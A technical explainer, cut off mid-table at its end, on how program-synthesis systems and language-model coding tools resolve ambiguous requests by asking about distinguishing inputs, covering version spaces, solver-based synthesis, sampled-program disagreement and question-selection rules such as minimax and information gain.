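# Clarifying what a programmer wants with distinguishing inputs and clarifying questions

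## What makes a request for a program ambiguous, and what can an answer settle?

A request for a program is ambiguous when programs that behave differently all satisfy it. For example, given the request "Find the shared elements of two lists", one program might treat the result as a set while another keeps duplicates. Both return [2,3] for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], so that example doesn't show which program the user wants. For [1,1,2] and [1,1,3], the first returns [1] and the second returns [1,1], so the user can choose between them by giving the correct output for that pair. Researchers in program synthesis, which constructs programs automatically from examples or descriptions, have developed ways to find such questions. The same ambiguity arises when a language model writes code from a sentence.

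This example, with slightly different lists, comes from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research article on the gap between what people ask of coding tools and what the code does. In the article, the user rejects the proposed result [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], which indicates to the system that the result should be a set.

Both programs in the example are *candidate programs* because they fit everything the user has said so far. The *target program* is the one whose behaviour the user has in mind, though the user may be unable to write it and may not have pictured it in full. A *distinguishing input* is one on which at least two candidate programs give different outputs. The lists [1,1,2] and [1,1,3] form a distinguishing input, but [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] do not. The *oracle* is whoever or whatever answers the questions. This is usually the user, but experimenters often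 use a program instead. In *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, the agent has to reconstruct a hidden function by running it on new inputs and reading the outputs.

Two candidates understate how much the request leaves open, because "keep duplicates" has more than one meaning. Suppose the first list holds 1 twice and the second holds it once. One program keeps only as many copies as both lists can match. Another keeps every element of the first list that occurs anywhere in the second. With the set program that makes three candidates, all of which return elements in the order of the first list:

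| Candidate program | [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [1,1,2] and [1,1,3] | [1,1,2] and [1,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared value once | [2,3] | [1] | [1] |
| As many copies as both lists can match | [2,3] | [1,1] | [1] |
| Every element of the first list that occurs in the second | [2,3] | [1,1] | [1,1] |

If the user says that [1,1,2] and [1,1,3] should give [1], one candidate is left. If the user says they should give [1,1], two are left, and separating them takes another question, about [1,1,2] and [1,3].

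The set of all candidate programs in a given language that fit the answers so far is the *version space*. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, took the idea from Mitchell's earlier work in machine learning, which dealt with rules for sorting objects into classes, and extended it to functions with outputs of any kind. They also defined what it means to run a whole version space V on an input i. The system applies every program f in V to the input and collects the results:

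exec_V(i) = {o : f(i) = o for some f in V}

An input is a distinguishing input exactly when this set has two or more members. For the first pair of lists in the table, the set is {[2,3]}; for the second, it is {[1], [1,1]}. After each answer, the system deletes the programs that gave any other output, so the version space never grows. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) puts the sets that such systems handle at up to 10^50 programs, so the systems store them in a compressed form instead of listing each program.

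### Why several programs remain

More examples shrink the version space, but in a general-purpose programming language no finite number of them determines a single behaviour. Any program that fits all the examples can be changed to return something else on one input that none of them covers, and it will still fit. Since there are infinitely many pairs of lists, there are infinitely many such changes. Most of the resulting programs are absurd, and *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) deals with them by ranking simpler programs first. Ranking helps much less with the three programs in the table, each of which a reasonable person might want.

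In a small enough language, a few answers can identify the program the user wants. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy language of conditional expressions over two numbers, x and y, which contains only nine programs with different behaviour. If the target program returns the smaller of the two numbers, the answers for (1,2) and (2,1) eliminate the other eight. With poorly chosen inputs, the user could answer any number of questions without identifying the target. For example, if every question sets x to 0 and y to 0 or more, the smaller number is always 0, so the target gives the same answers as the program that always returns 0.

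A request can be ambiguous without its writer noticing. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Applied to [1,2,3,2,4], it can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) discuss a request from a popular set of Python exercises for a function to recognise "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". They point out that it leaves open how many sequences there may be and whether the whole string must have that form or only part of it.

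A request written in formal notation can still be ambiguous. Lahiri cites a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language designed for machine-checked proofs about programs. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. A single example with the expected output [2,3] rules that program out.

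### Differences that need no question

If two programs return the same output for every input, no answer about behaviour can separate them, and either is acceptable. For example, one program may find shared values by comparing every pair of elements, and another by looking values up in an index. In Ji and colleagues' definition of the task, two programs are distinguishable if some question has a different answer for each, and the goal is to find any program that is indistinguishable from the target. Questioning stops when all the remaining programs agree on every question the system can ask.

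Which inputs matter depends on what the program is for. Gulwani, who studied spreadsheet help forums, describes a thread in which a user wanted to extract a phone number from rows of mixed text. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, but failed on a row with no bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen, but failed on a row where a name contained an earlier hyphen. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, a hyphen and four more, and the user was satisfied. A program that accepted only digits in those places, or only numbers beginning with 865, would behave differently on some strings, but perhaps not on any this user had.

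For that reason Gulwani's own system runs all the candidates on every row of the spreadsheet and highlights the rows where their results differ, rather than trying to narrow the candidates to a single behaviour. A later article, *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, also considers users who want to reuse a program on other data. The rows on the screen are not enough for them, so the system can construct a new distinguishing input to show how two programs differ.

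### The forms a question can take

In an *output question*, the system shows the user an input and asks for the correct output. For example, it might ask what the program should return for [1,1,2] and [1,1,3]. If the user types [1], the system discards every candidate program that returns anything else. The user has to work out the output without help, which is easy for three-element lists but tedious for long records.

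A *pass/fail question* adds a proposed output: should the program return [1,1] for these lists? A yes keeps only the candidates that return [1,1], while a no removes only those, which may settle little when the candidates produce many different outputs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built both pass/fail and output questions and found advantages in each. Pass/fail questions demand less of the user, and they extend to tests that are more than an input with an output, such as a check on what a data structure returns after a series of operations. With output questions, the user supplies the correct result, so the language model doesn't have to guess it. Users of their system can also answer that a test is undefined, for example when it proposes a value for the square root of −4. The same answer would suit a question about the elements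 that a list shares with the number 5.

The system can also offer a *choice among outputs*, which it gets by running the candidate programs. For example, it might ask whether the result should be [1], [1,1] or something else. In Gulwani's spreadsheet tool, right-clicking a cell opens a list of the results that other candidates give there, with room to type a new one. Users need that room because the target program may not be among the candidates, and with a closed list they would then have to pick a wrong answer.

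A *clarifying question* is asked in ordinary language, such as "If a value occurs more than once in both lists, should the result repeat it?" One reply covers every input with repeated values, and the user doesn't have to compute an output. But "yes" is consistent with two of the three programs in the table, and the reply must be translated into a condition on programs before it can eliminate any. When the user gives an expected output instead, the system can run the candidates and compare their outputs with it directly. Le and colleagues describe a form between the two, in which the system asks whether the program should use a particular input and the user picks "always", "never" or "maybe". Each of these replies has a fixed formal meaning, unlike a free-form reply to a language model.

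### From spreadsheets to language models

Much of the early work served people who do not program. Lau and colleagues built SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations, often from a single one. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, by Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), combined learning from an oracle's answers with automatic constraint solvers, and used the method for tasks such as understanding deliberately obscured malware. Gulwani's spreadsheet tool followed a year later, and its technology became Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013. Flash Fill relied on users to look over the results and correct any errors, which is a weak safeguard in a large spreadsheet. Le and colleagues quote a writer of well-known Excel textbooks who expected many people to glance at a few filled cells and assume that the rest had worked.

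These systems searched small languages designed for one kind of task, where a solver or a compact data structure can find inputs on which the candidates differ. Language models aren't restricted to such languages, but without that restriction these inputs are harder to find. Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, wrote plausible Python from a sentence, and Lahiri and colleagues applied the older idea to it in TiCoder, which asks the user about tests that separate the model's candidates. By 2026 coding agents were planning, writing and testing whole features from brief prompts. Lahiri describes developers who accept the result with little or no review, so a person who would have objected to [1,1] at once may never see the function that returns it.

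### What asking costs

Questions take the user's time, and users have little patience. Users in Lau and colleagues' study did not want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. Le and colleagues found that people were willing to go through many rounds, but got frustrated if the system took longer than a second or two to respond in each. People also take time to sort out ambiguity among themselves. The exchanges Gulwani found on help forums ran to several rounds over several days.

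Answers can also be wrong. If a user who wants a set types [1,1] by mistake, the system deletes the set program, and no later answer restores it unless the designers have allowed for error. In an example from Gulwani, a user reformatting the name Kimberly Jones mistakenly typed "Kimberley, J." The system could catch the slip because a simple rule explained the other rows but not this one. Other mistakes break no such rule. Le and colleagues observe that end users often lack a clear understanding of the full specification. Someone who has never thought about repeated values has to decide about them on the spot, and may decide differently after seeing what the program is for.

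A system that asks questions only where its candidate programs disagree cannot detect a mistake they all share. The three programs in the table all keep the order of the first list. Given [3,1] and [1,3], they all return [3,1], so the system doesn't ask about order, even if the user wants the sorted result [1,3]. Lahiri and colleagues' method returns only programs from the set that the model wrote at the start, so no answer can correct a misreading common to all of them. Gulwani's tool has a similar limit because its language cannot express some tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week. If an answer contradicts every candidate, the version space becomes empty and the failure is at least visible. But if no question concerns order, the user can answer every question correctly and still receive a program that doesn't sort the result.

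## How does a system find an input on which candidate programs disagree?

A system with only a few candidate programs can run them all on one input after another until two outputs differ. If there are too many candidates to list, it has to search the programs and the inputs together. Jha and colleagues did this with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. No solver can do this reliably for ordinary Python, so systems built on language models sample many programs, run them on many inputs and compare the outputs.

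### Describing programs to a solver

Jha and colleagues' method builds programs from a library of components, which are small operations such as adding 1. The solver receives a formula relating each component's inputs to its output. Each line of a program applies one component to the program's input or to the results of earlier lines. A program uses each component only once, so a user who expects to need two additions puts two addition components in the library. A component can be an if-then-else choice, but the programs have no loops. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) describes the method in detail.

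Jha's first benchmark is a program that clears the lowest 1 bit of a number x. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, and clearing its lowest 1 gives 100, which is 4. The expression x AND (x−1) does this for every x, where AND compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one. Suppose the library holds just three components: the constant 0, subtracting 1, and AND. The target program then looks like this:

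| Line | Contents | Takes its arguments from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the input x | |
| 1 | the constant 0 | |
| 2 | subtract 1 | line 0 |
| 3 | AND | lines 0 and 2 |

The last line gives the result. If AND takes both its arguments from line 2, the program returns x−1, because the AND of a number with itself is the same number. If AND takes them from lines 1 and 2, the program returns 0 for every x. Choosing a program therefore means choosing whole numbers, which a solver can do. No two components may share a line, and each may take its arguments only from earlier lines. As components are added, the number of possible programs grows exponentially, but according to Samanta's lecture slides *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, the size of such a formula grows only with the square of the number of components.

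### The two solver calls

The system begins by asking the oracle for the correct output on an arbitrary input. It then repeats these steps:

1. The solver looks for a program that fits every example so far. If there is none, the system reports that the library is insufficient.
2. The solver looks for a second program that also fits every example, together with an input on which the two programs differ.
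3. If it finds them, the system asks the oracle for the correct output on that input, adds the answer to the examples and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops, with the first program as its result.

To write the second step as a formula, let L be the line numbers that describe the first program and E the set of examples so far. Let φ(L, I, O) mean that program L returns output O on input I. Program L fits the examples if φ(L, α, β) holds for every example in E, where α is the input and β is the correct output. Jha calls this condition Behave_E(L). The input I is a distinguishing input for L if

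∃ L′, O, O′ : Behave_E(L′) ∧ φ(L, I, O) ∧ φ(L′, I, O′) ∧ O ≠ O′

In words, another program L′ fits all the examples, but on input I, L returns O and L′ returns a different output, O′. The solver chooses I and L′ at the same time, so the system never has to list the other candidates.

With the three-component library, programs can behave in only five different ways. Suppose the first example is that 1 gives 0. That rules out the programs that return x unchanged and those that return a number with every bit set to 1. Three behaviours remain:

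| Candidate program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x−1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x AND (x−1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the solver first proposes x−1, it might then find that the constant 0 differs from it on the distinguishing input 2. The oracle answers that 2 should give 0, which removes x−1. The solver next proposes the constant 0 and finds that x AND (x−1) differs from it on input 3. The oracle answers that 3 should give 2, which removes the constant. In the third round, the solver proposes x AND (x−1) and proves that no other fitting program differs from it on any input.

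That took two questions after the first example, but one could have been enough. All three candidates give different outputs for 6, so the answer 4 would have removed both wrong programs at once. The formula accepts any input on which another candidate disagrees with the current program, so a system needs an additional rule for ranking inputs in order to prefer 6.

### What stopping proves

When the solver finds no distinguishing input, every program in the library that fits the answers behaves the same way on all inputs. If the library can express the target program, the result must therefore be correct. The process must also end if there are finitely many possible inputs, because each question is about a new one.

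None of this helps if the library's components can't express the program the user wants. Suppose the user wants to clear the lowest unbroken run of 1s, so that 3 (11 in binary) gives 0 and 11 (1011) gives 8 (1000). The three components can't be combined to do this. The user correctly answers 0 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The solver then proves that the constant 0 is the only function within the library that fits these answers, so the system returns a program that gives 0 for 11 instead of 8.

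The system would have detected the failure if it had asked about the input 11. After the first example, the three candidates return 10, 0 and 10 for that input. The correct answer, 8, contradicts all of them, so the system would have reported that the library was insufficient. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012), by one of the method's inventors, explains that a library lacking the target can lead either to a report of failure or to a wrong program that fits every example.

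Jha's remedy is to have a second oracle judge the whole program at the end. Judging a whole program is harder than giving the output for one input, so the method does this only once, when a single behaviour remains. If the oracle rejects the program, the search ends. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) explains that the problem then has no solution, because every other program that fits the answers behaves the same as the rejected one.

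Polgreen and colleagues contrast this method with counterexample-guided synthesis, in which an oracle checks each candidate and either accepts it or returns an input on which it fails. A solver can be the oracle when there is a formal specification to check against. Without a specification, the user would have to find the failing input unaided, whereas with distinguishing inputs the system finds the input and the user only has to supply the output.

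### How well the solver worked

Jha tested the method on 25 tasks with a tool called Brahma, which found the desired program for every one. Twenty-two of the tasks came from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks, and their solutions run from 2 to 12 lines. One task was to clear the lowest run of 1s, this time with a larger library. Starting from a single example, Brahma returned (((x−1) OR x)+1) AND x after six questions. Few programmers would think of that expression, though anyone can look at a short string of bits and work out the right output.

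The other three tasks were to recover simple code from deliberately obscured code, some of it modelled on the Conficker and MyDoom worms. The obscured program served as the oracle, and Brahma ran it on each distinguishing input. One program multiplied a number by 45 through a loop full of confusing conditions, and Brahma reduced it to four lines of shifts and additions. Seshia reports that this took less than half a second, and that Brahma was equally quick, under half a second, on a second program that swapped two network addresses. The number of questions depends on what the code computes, so obscuring the code further doesn't increase it.

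These programs are short, and people chose the operations used to build them. For the bit-manipulation tasks, Jha started with a standard library of operations such as AND, OR, negation and adding 1. If Brahma reported that the library was insufficient, the user suggested more operations and ran the tool again. For the obscured code, the library came from the operations in that code. A user with a vaguer task would have less guidance in choosing operations, and adding every one that might be useful would make the search much larger.

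Jha also tried finding inputs without the solver. One variant drew them at random. A second variant set the last two bits of the first four inputs to 00, 01, 10 and 11, drew the other bits at random, and went back to the solver if it needed more inputs. The last bits matter most because, in programs built from addition, subtraction and the basic logical operations, each output bit depends only on input bits in the same position or to its right. For the lowest-bit task, four such inputs are always enough, because any input ending in 10 rules out x−1 and any input ending in 11 rules out the constant 0. But when random inputs reveal no difference, the remaining programs may be equivalent, or the system may have missed the inputs that separate them.

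### Running sampled Python programs

For ordinary Python, that uncertainty is unavoidable. Python programs can loop indefinitely and call almost any other code, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every pair of them whether they behave the same on all inputs. There is also no small library from which to build the candidates.

A language model can supply candidate programs if the system gives it the same request many times, with some randomness in its replies. The system runs the programs on a set of inputs and, for each input, groups the programs that return the same output. For example, seven of ten programs for finding the shared elements of two lists might return [1] for [1,1,2] and [1,1,3], while the other three return [1,1]. The system can then ask the user about that pair of lists.

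Starting from realistic inputs and mutating them, for instance by changing a value or shuffling a list, usually works better than generating inputs at random. Suppose one program returns each value shared by two lists once, and another returns as many copies of it as both lists contain. The programs disagree only if some value occurs at least twice in both lists. If the system draws two lists of three whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 at random, this happens about nine times in a billion. If it instead shuffles [1,1,2] and [1,1,3], the repeated 1s remain and the programs still disagree.

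Other systems look for inputs in a more directed way. Sharma and David (2025) use symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as unknown and works out which values would make the program follow a particular path. APEL, which turns questions into database queries, searches for small databases on which the candidate queries give different results. A language model can also write the test inputs, as in TiCoder.

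### Disagreement as a measure of error

Disagreement among sampled programs also gives some indication of how often they are wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently return different outputs on a randomly generated input. Its *error* is the probability that one such program returns something other than the correct output. They prove that

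incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so half the incoherence (the chance that they disagree) is a lower bound on the error. A system can estimate this bound without knowing any correct answers.

In the example where the programs split seven to three, two programs drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error on that input is at least 0.21. The actual error is 0.3 if [1] is correct, 0.7 if [1,1] is correct and 1 if neither is. The probability of disagreement is the same in all three cases, so the system still needs to ask the user.

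Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models, all released by mid-2025, on two sets of Python tasks, HumanEval (164 handwritten tasks) and a version of MBPP (426 crowdsourced tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task. For each task, the researchers generated 1,000 inputs by mutating the test inputs supplied with it, and on each input they compared two programs picked at random from the ten. Averaged over the models, they found disagreement on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had at least one observed error.

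The amount of disagreement is less useful for estimating how large the error is. On MBPP the average incoherence was 12%, which guarantees an error of at least 6%, but the actual error was 30%. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on the two sets. Across tasks for a single model, incoherence correlated less strongly with error, at 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Incoherence is therefore better suited to comparing models than to judging whether the code for a particular request is right.

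The theorem also assumes that each task has exactly one correct behaviour. Any disagreement then means that some program is wrong, so the method gives no false alarms. If the request is ambiguous, however, two readings may both be reasonable until the user chooses, and the disagreement shows where a question would be useful.

### When every sample shares a misreading

Programs that make the same mistake can agree with each other, so agreement does not show that they are correct. A user might ask for duplicates to be removed and want every repeated value dropped. If all ten sampled programs instead keep one copy of each repeated value, the incoherence is zero although every program is wrong.

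Valentin and colleagues measured how much error goes undetected in this way. On tasks where they saw no disagreement among the samples, an average of 19% of outputs were still wrong on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. A stronger model helped little on MBPP, where the undetected error was 21% both for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, and for Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs incorrect. Part of the 19% may therefore come from tasks where the reference program follows one reading of the description and all the samples follow another, as happens when a model misunderstands what a user meant.

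Sampling more programs helps up to a point. For GPT-4o, Valentin and colleagues found disagreement on this share of the tasks with errors:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Going from 10 programs to 50 raised the cost of the MBPP run from about $9 to $44. Generating more inputs made less difference, as going from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. This suggests that for most of the missed errors, no sampled program behaved differently on any input, so even a perfect search over inputs would have found nothing.

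Raising the model's temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes its replies more random, also increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Some of these gains may come from easy cases, however. A larger or more varied sample is more likely to include one program with a mistake the others don't share, which counts as an error on the task and also causes a disagreement. Catching more of these mistakes doesn't help when every program misreads the request.

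If the same model writes both the programs and the test inputs, the inputs can miss the same cases as the programs. A model that has overlooked repeated values may write code that mishandles them and then propose only lists without repeats. Valentin and colleagues had a related concern, that a model's code might look better on inputs from the same model, so they took their starting inputs from the benchmarks. A system working from a new request has no benchmark, so its starting inputs have to come from the user's own data, automatic generation or a language model.

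## Which disagreement should it ask about first?

Every distinguishing input lets the user rule out at least one candidate program, but some rule out many more than others. In the lowest-bit example, the solver asked about 2 and then 3, although a single question about 6 would have been enough. To ask fewer questions, a system needs a way to score inputs. Two common methods are minimax, which scores an input by the least helpful answer the user could give, and information gain, which averages over all possible answers.

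### Scoring inputs for nine programs

The toy language of Ji and colleagues is small enough to score by hand. Its nine programs are 0, x, y and six of the form "if A ≤ B then x else y". The table shows what each returns on three inputs, with x first and y second:

| Program | (−1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| if 0 ≤ x then x else y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
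| if x ≤ 0 then x else y | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| if 0 ≤ y then x else y | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| if y ≤ 0 then x else y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then x else y | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| if y ≤ x then x else y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the input (−1,1), one of the nine programs returns 0, four return −1 and four return 1, so any answer removes at least five. On (0,1), six programs return 0, so an answer of 0 would remove only three.

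No input splits the programs better than (−1,1). Apart from the constant 0, the programs form four pairs: x with y, and each conditional with the one whose condition is reversed. If x and y differ and neither is 0, one program in each pair returns x and the other returns y. Every such input splits the nine programs into groups of 4, 4 and 1. On any other input, at least five programs agree.

If a system only asks about inputs where x is 0 and y is 0 or more, its questions soon stop ruling out programs. Once the user has answered 0 for (0,1), the six remaining programs, including "if x ≤ y then x else y" and the constant 0, all return 0 on every such input.

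### The minimax rule and information gain

Both rules start from a *prior*, the probability that the system gives each candidate program before the user answers any question. If the system has no reason to favour any of the nine programs, each gets 1/9. After each answer, the system scales up the probabilities of the remaining programs so that they again add up to 1.

For a question q, let P(a | q) be the total probability of the remaining programs that give the answer a. The *minimax rule* selects

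argmin_q max_a P(a | q)

The least helpful answer to a question is the most probable one, because it rules out the least. The rule is to ask the question whose most probable answer has the lowest probability.

*Information gain* is the expected fall, in bits, in uncertainty about the target program. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which for nine equally likely programs comes to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Computing the expected fall directly would mean working out the entropy that remains after every possible answer. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use a shortcut. Each program gives exactly one answer to each question, so the information gain equals the entropy of the answer itself:

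gain(q) = −Σ_a P(a | q) log₂ P(a | q)

The best question is therefore the one whose answer the system can predict least well. For (−1,1), the gain is 2 × (4/9) log₂(9/4) + (1/9) log₂ 9, which is 1.39 bits. The three inputs in the table score as follows:

| Input | Group sizes | Largest share that can remain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,1) | 4, 4, 1 | 4/9 | 1.39 bits |
| (1,0) | 5, 4 | 5/9 | 0.99 bits |
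| (0,1) | 6, 3 | 6/9 | 0.92 bits |

Here both rules select (−1,1), but they don't always agree. Suppose the user has already said that (0,1) should give 0, which leaves six programs. The system can now ask only about (−1,1) or (1,0). The six programs split into groups of 3 and 3 on (1,0), and into groups of 4, 1 and 1 on (−1,1). The minimax rule selects (1,0) because at most three programs will remain, compared with four for (−1,1). Information gain selects (−1,1), which gives 1.25 bits compared with 1 bit for (1,0), because the answer has a one in three chance of identifying the program at once.

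If the system could also ask about (2,1), the six programs would split into groups of 3, 2 and 1. That would raise the information gain to 1.46 bits, but the minimax rule would score (2,1) and (1,0) equally because the largest group has three programs in both cases. When a question has only two possible answers, such as pass or fail, both rules always favour the most even split.

Both rules choose each question without planning the ones after it. Ji and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the fewest expected questions is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known. They instead use the minimax rule, which has a proven limit on how much worse it can be than the best plan.

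### How the prior changes the choice

Xiong, who worked on the method with Ji, illustrates the effect of the prior in the slides *交互式程序综合中的问题选择* ("Question selection in interactive program synthesis"). The candidates are the 1,000 tests "x > 0", "x > 1" and so on up to "x > 999". If all are equally likely, the best input is 500, which splits them in half. If instead "x > 0" has a probability of 0.5005 and each of the others has 0.0005, the best input is 1, for which only "x > 0" returns true. An answer of true then identifies the program, and an answer of false leaves candidates with a total probability of 0.4995. Asking about 500 could leave candidates with a total probability of 0.75.

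The prior also depends on whether the system counts programs by their text or by their behaviour. The toy language's grammar produces twelve program texts for nine behaviours, because conditions such as x ≤ x are always true. If each text has a probability of 1/12, the four texts that always return x together have 4/12. The input (−1,1) is still among the best, but its least helpful answer now leaves 7/12 of the probability instead of 4/9.

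Le and colleagues proposed a score for systems that can rank programs but have no reliable probabilities for them. The score favours questions likely to promote highly ranked programs.

### Applying the rule to a sample

Using the minimax rule exactly means checking every program against every input and every possible answer. With 32-bit numbers, even the nine toy programs give 9 × 2⁹⁶ combinations. Ji and colleagues' first method, SampleSy, draws a small sample of the remaining programs according to the prior and applies the rule only to those. If the sample consists of 0, y and "if 0 ≤ y then x else y", SampleSy can still select the input (−1,1), on which all three return different outputs.

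SampleSy also avoids going through the inputs one by one. It uses an SMT solver to check whether there is an input on which at most t of the sampled programs return the same output, and finds the smallest t for which one exists by binary search. The formula only compares the sampled programs in pairs, so its size doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible.

While the user works out an answer, SampleSy draws more programs in the background and checks whether any disagreement remains. The user therefore waits at most about two seconds for the next question. The check covers all remaining candidates, including those outside the sample, so a poor sample can lead to a weak question but can't make the system stop too soon.

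Ji and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a question much worse than the true minimax choice falls exponentially as the sample grows. In their tests, a limit of 20 programs led to only 3.6% more questions on program repair tasks and 0.5% more on string tasks than a limit of 5,000. A limit of two was too low, leading to 50.0% more questions for repair and 12.7% more for strings on the hardest 30% of tasks.

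### Stopping before every doubt is gone

Near the end of a session, SampleSy can ask several questions about programs that are very unlikely to be the target. In one of Xiong's examples, "x > 1" has a probability of 0.997, and three other tests have 0.001 each. Returning "x > 1" at once would be wrong only 0.3% of the time, but SampleSy keeps asking. The second method, EpsSy, can stop at such a point while keeping the probability of returning a wrong program within a limit ε.

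EpsSy stops when at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the sampled programs behave identically. It can also stop after testing a guess, which is a likely program proposed by a separate synthesiser. To test the guess, EpsSy looks for an input on which about half or more of the sampled programs disagree with it, and asks the user for the correct output. If the guess is wrong, the answer has roughly an even chance of exposing it. In the experiments, EpsSy accepted a guess after it survived five such questions, which a wrong guess would do about once in 32 attempts. If an answer contradicts the guess, EpsSy takes a new one and restarts the count.

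The question most likely to refute a wrong guess may rule out few other programs. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the sample contains 0, x, y and the conditionals that test 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, and the guess is y. On (0,−1), y returns −1 and the other five programs return 0. If one of those five is the target, the answer rules out only the guess. On (−1,1), only three of the five contradict the guess, but any answer rules out at least three of the six programs. EpsSy requires only that about half the sample contradict the guess, so it can select (−1,1).

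### How many questions the rules saved

Ji and colleagues tested both methods on 166 tasks. Sixteen came from repairs of real Java bugs, and 150 were string tasks of the kind people do in spreadsheets. For comparison, a third method picked distinguishing inputs at random, as earlier systems had done. The average numbers of questions were:

| Method | Program repair | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing input | 13.0 | 4.1 |
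| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

According to Ji and colleagues, random choice took 38.5% more questions than SampleSy on repair tasks and 13.9% more on string tasks. It took 54.4% more than EpsSy on repair tasks and 35.0% more on string tasks. The averages in the table imply larger gaps, probably because hard tasks weigh more heavily in them. On the hardest 30% of repair tasks, random choice took 117% more questions than SampleSy. EpsSy's overall error rate was 0.60%.

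For a typical string task, SampleSy saved less than one question, and a system that picked any distinguishing input would have done nearly as well. Choosing the input carefully mattered much more on long tasks, where the benefits of good questions add up. Even so, SampleSy needed up to 18 questions, which is a lot for a user to answer.

SampleSy didn't need an accurate prior. By default, it gave higher probabilities to shorter programs. When it treated all programs as equally likely, the average for repair tasks rose from 7.4 to 9.9 questions, still well below the 13.0 for random choice. On the string tasks, the average fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3. All these figures come from a simulated user who took one minute over each answer and never made a mistake.

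Later systems adapt the minimax rule to other kinds of question. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programs that use a neural network to read images. In the paper's example, four candidate programs each count the handwritten amounts that meet some condition, and the user has said that the correct count is 2. The network's output leaves one digit as either a 0 or an 8. If the user says 0, one candidate is ruled out because it can no longer produce 2, and if the user says 8, two are. Asking about this digit therefore removes at least a quarter of the candidates, while asking about another digit, which may be a 6 or a 9, might remove none.

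The SmartLabel tool found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds. Earlier methods found it in at most 65%, because they assumed the network's readings were correct and so could discard the right program when the network misread an image.

### Choosing rows in a large spreadsheet

Tiwari and colleagues at Microsoft used information gain to choose which row of a data set to show the user. They call the chosen row a *significant input*. In one of their examples, three equally likely programs extract part of a string. The programs return 1, 1 and 11 on "foo1bar11baz", which gives an information gain of 0.9 bits. They return a, 1 and −1 on "fooabar-1baz". This is the better row to ask about because all three outputs differ, which raises the gain to 1.6 bits.

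Tiwari and colleagues made one exception to the formula by treating every empty value as different from every other. A program returns an empty value when it can't handle a row, and all three programs do so on a string such as "uvw". If these empty values counted as agreement, the row would score 0. Treating them as different raises the score to 1.6 bits, so the system can ask about a row that none of its candidates can handle, which a search for ordinary disagreements would miss.

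Real data sets can have tens of thousands of rows, many of them alike, so the system groups rows of similar shape and considers only a few from each group. If the user has shown that "12 in" should become "12", the row "30 cm" falls into a different group, so the system may ask about it. The system can also group rows by the output of its top-ranked program. A row then stands out if the program should extract a year from it but returns something that doesn't look like one.

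Tiwari and colleagues tested the method on 791 string tasks. In the baseline, a simulated user looked through the results and corrected the first wrong row. The table shows how many tasks each version solved, how often it asked about a row that its current program already had right, and how often it stopped with a wrong program and left the user to find the error:

| Version | Solved within one round | Solved within four rounds | Unneeded questions | Errors left to the user |
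|---|---|---|---|---|
| User finds the first wrong row | 11 | 184 | 0 | 4,840 |
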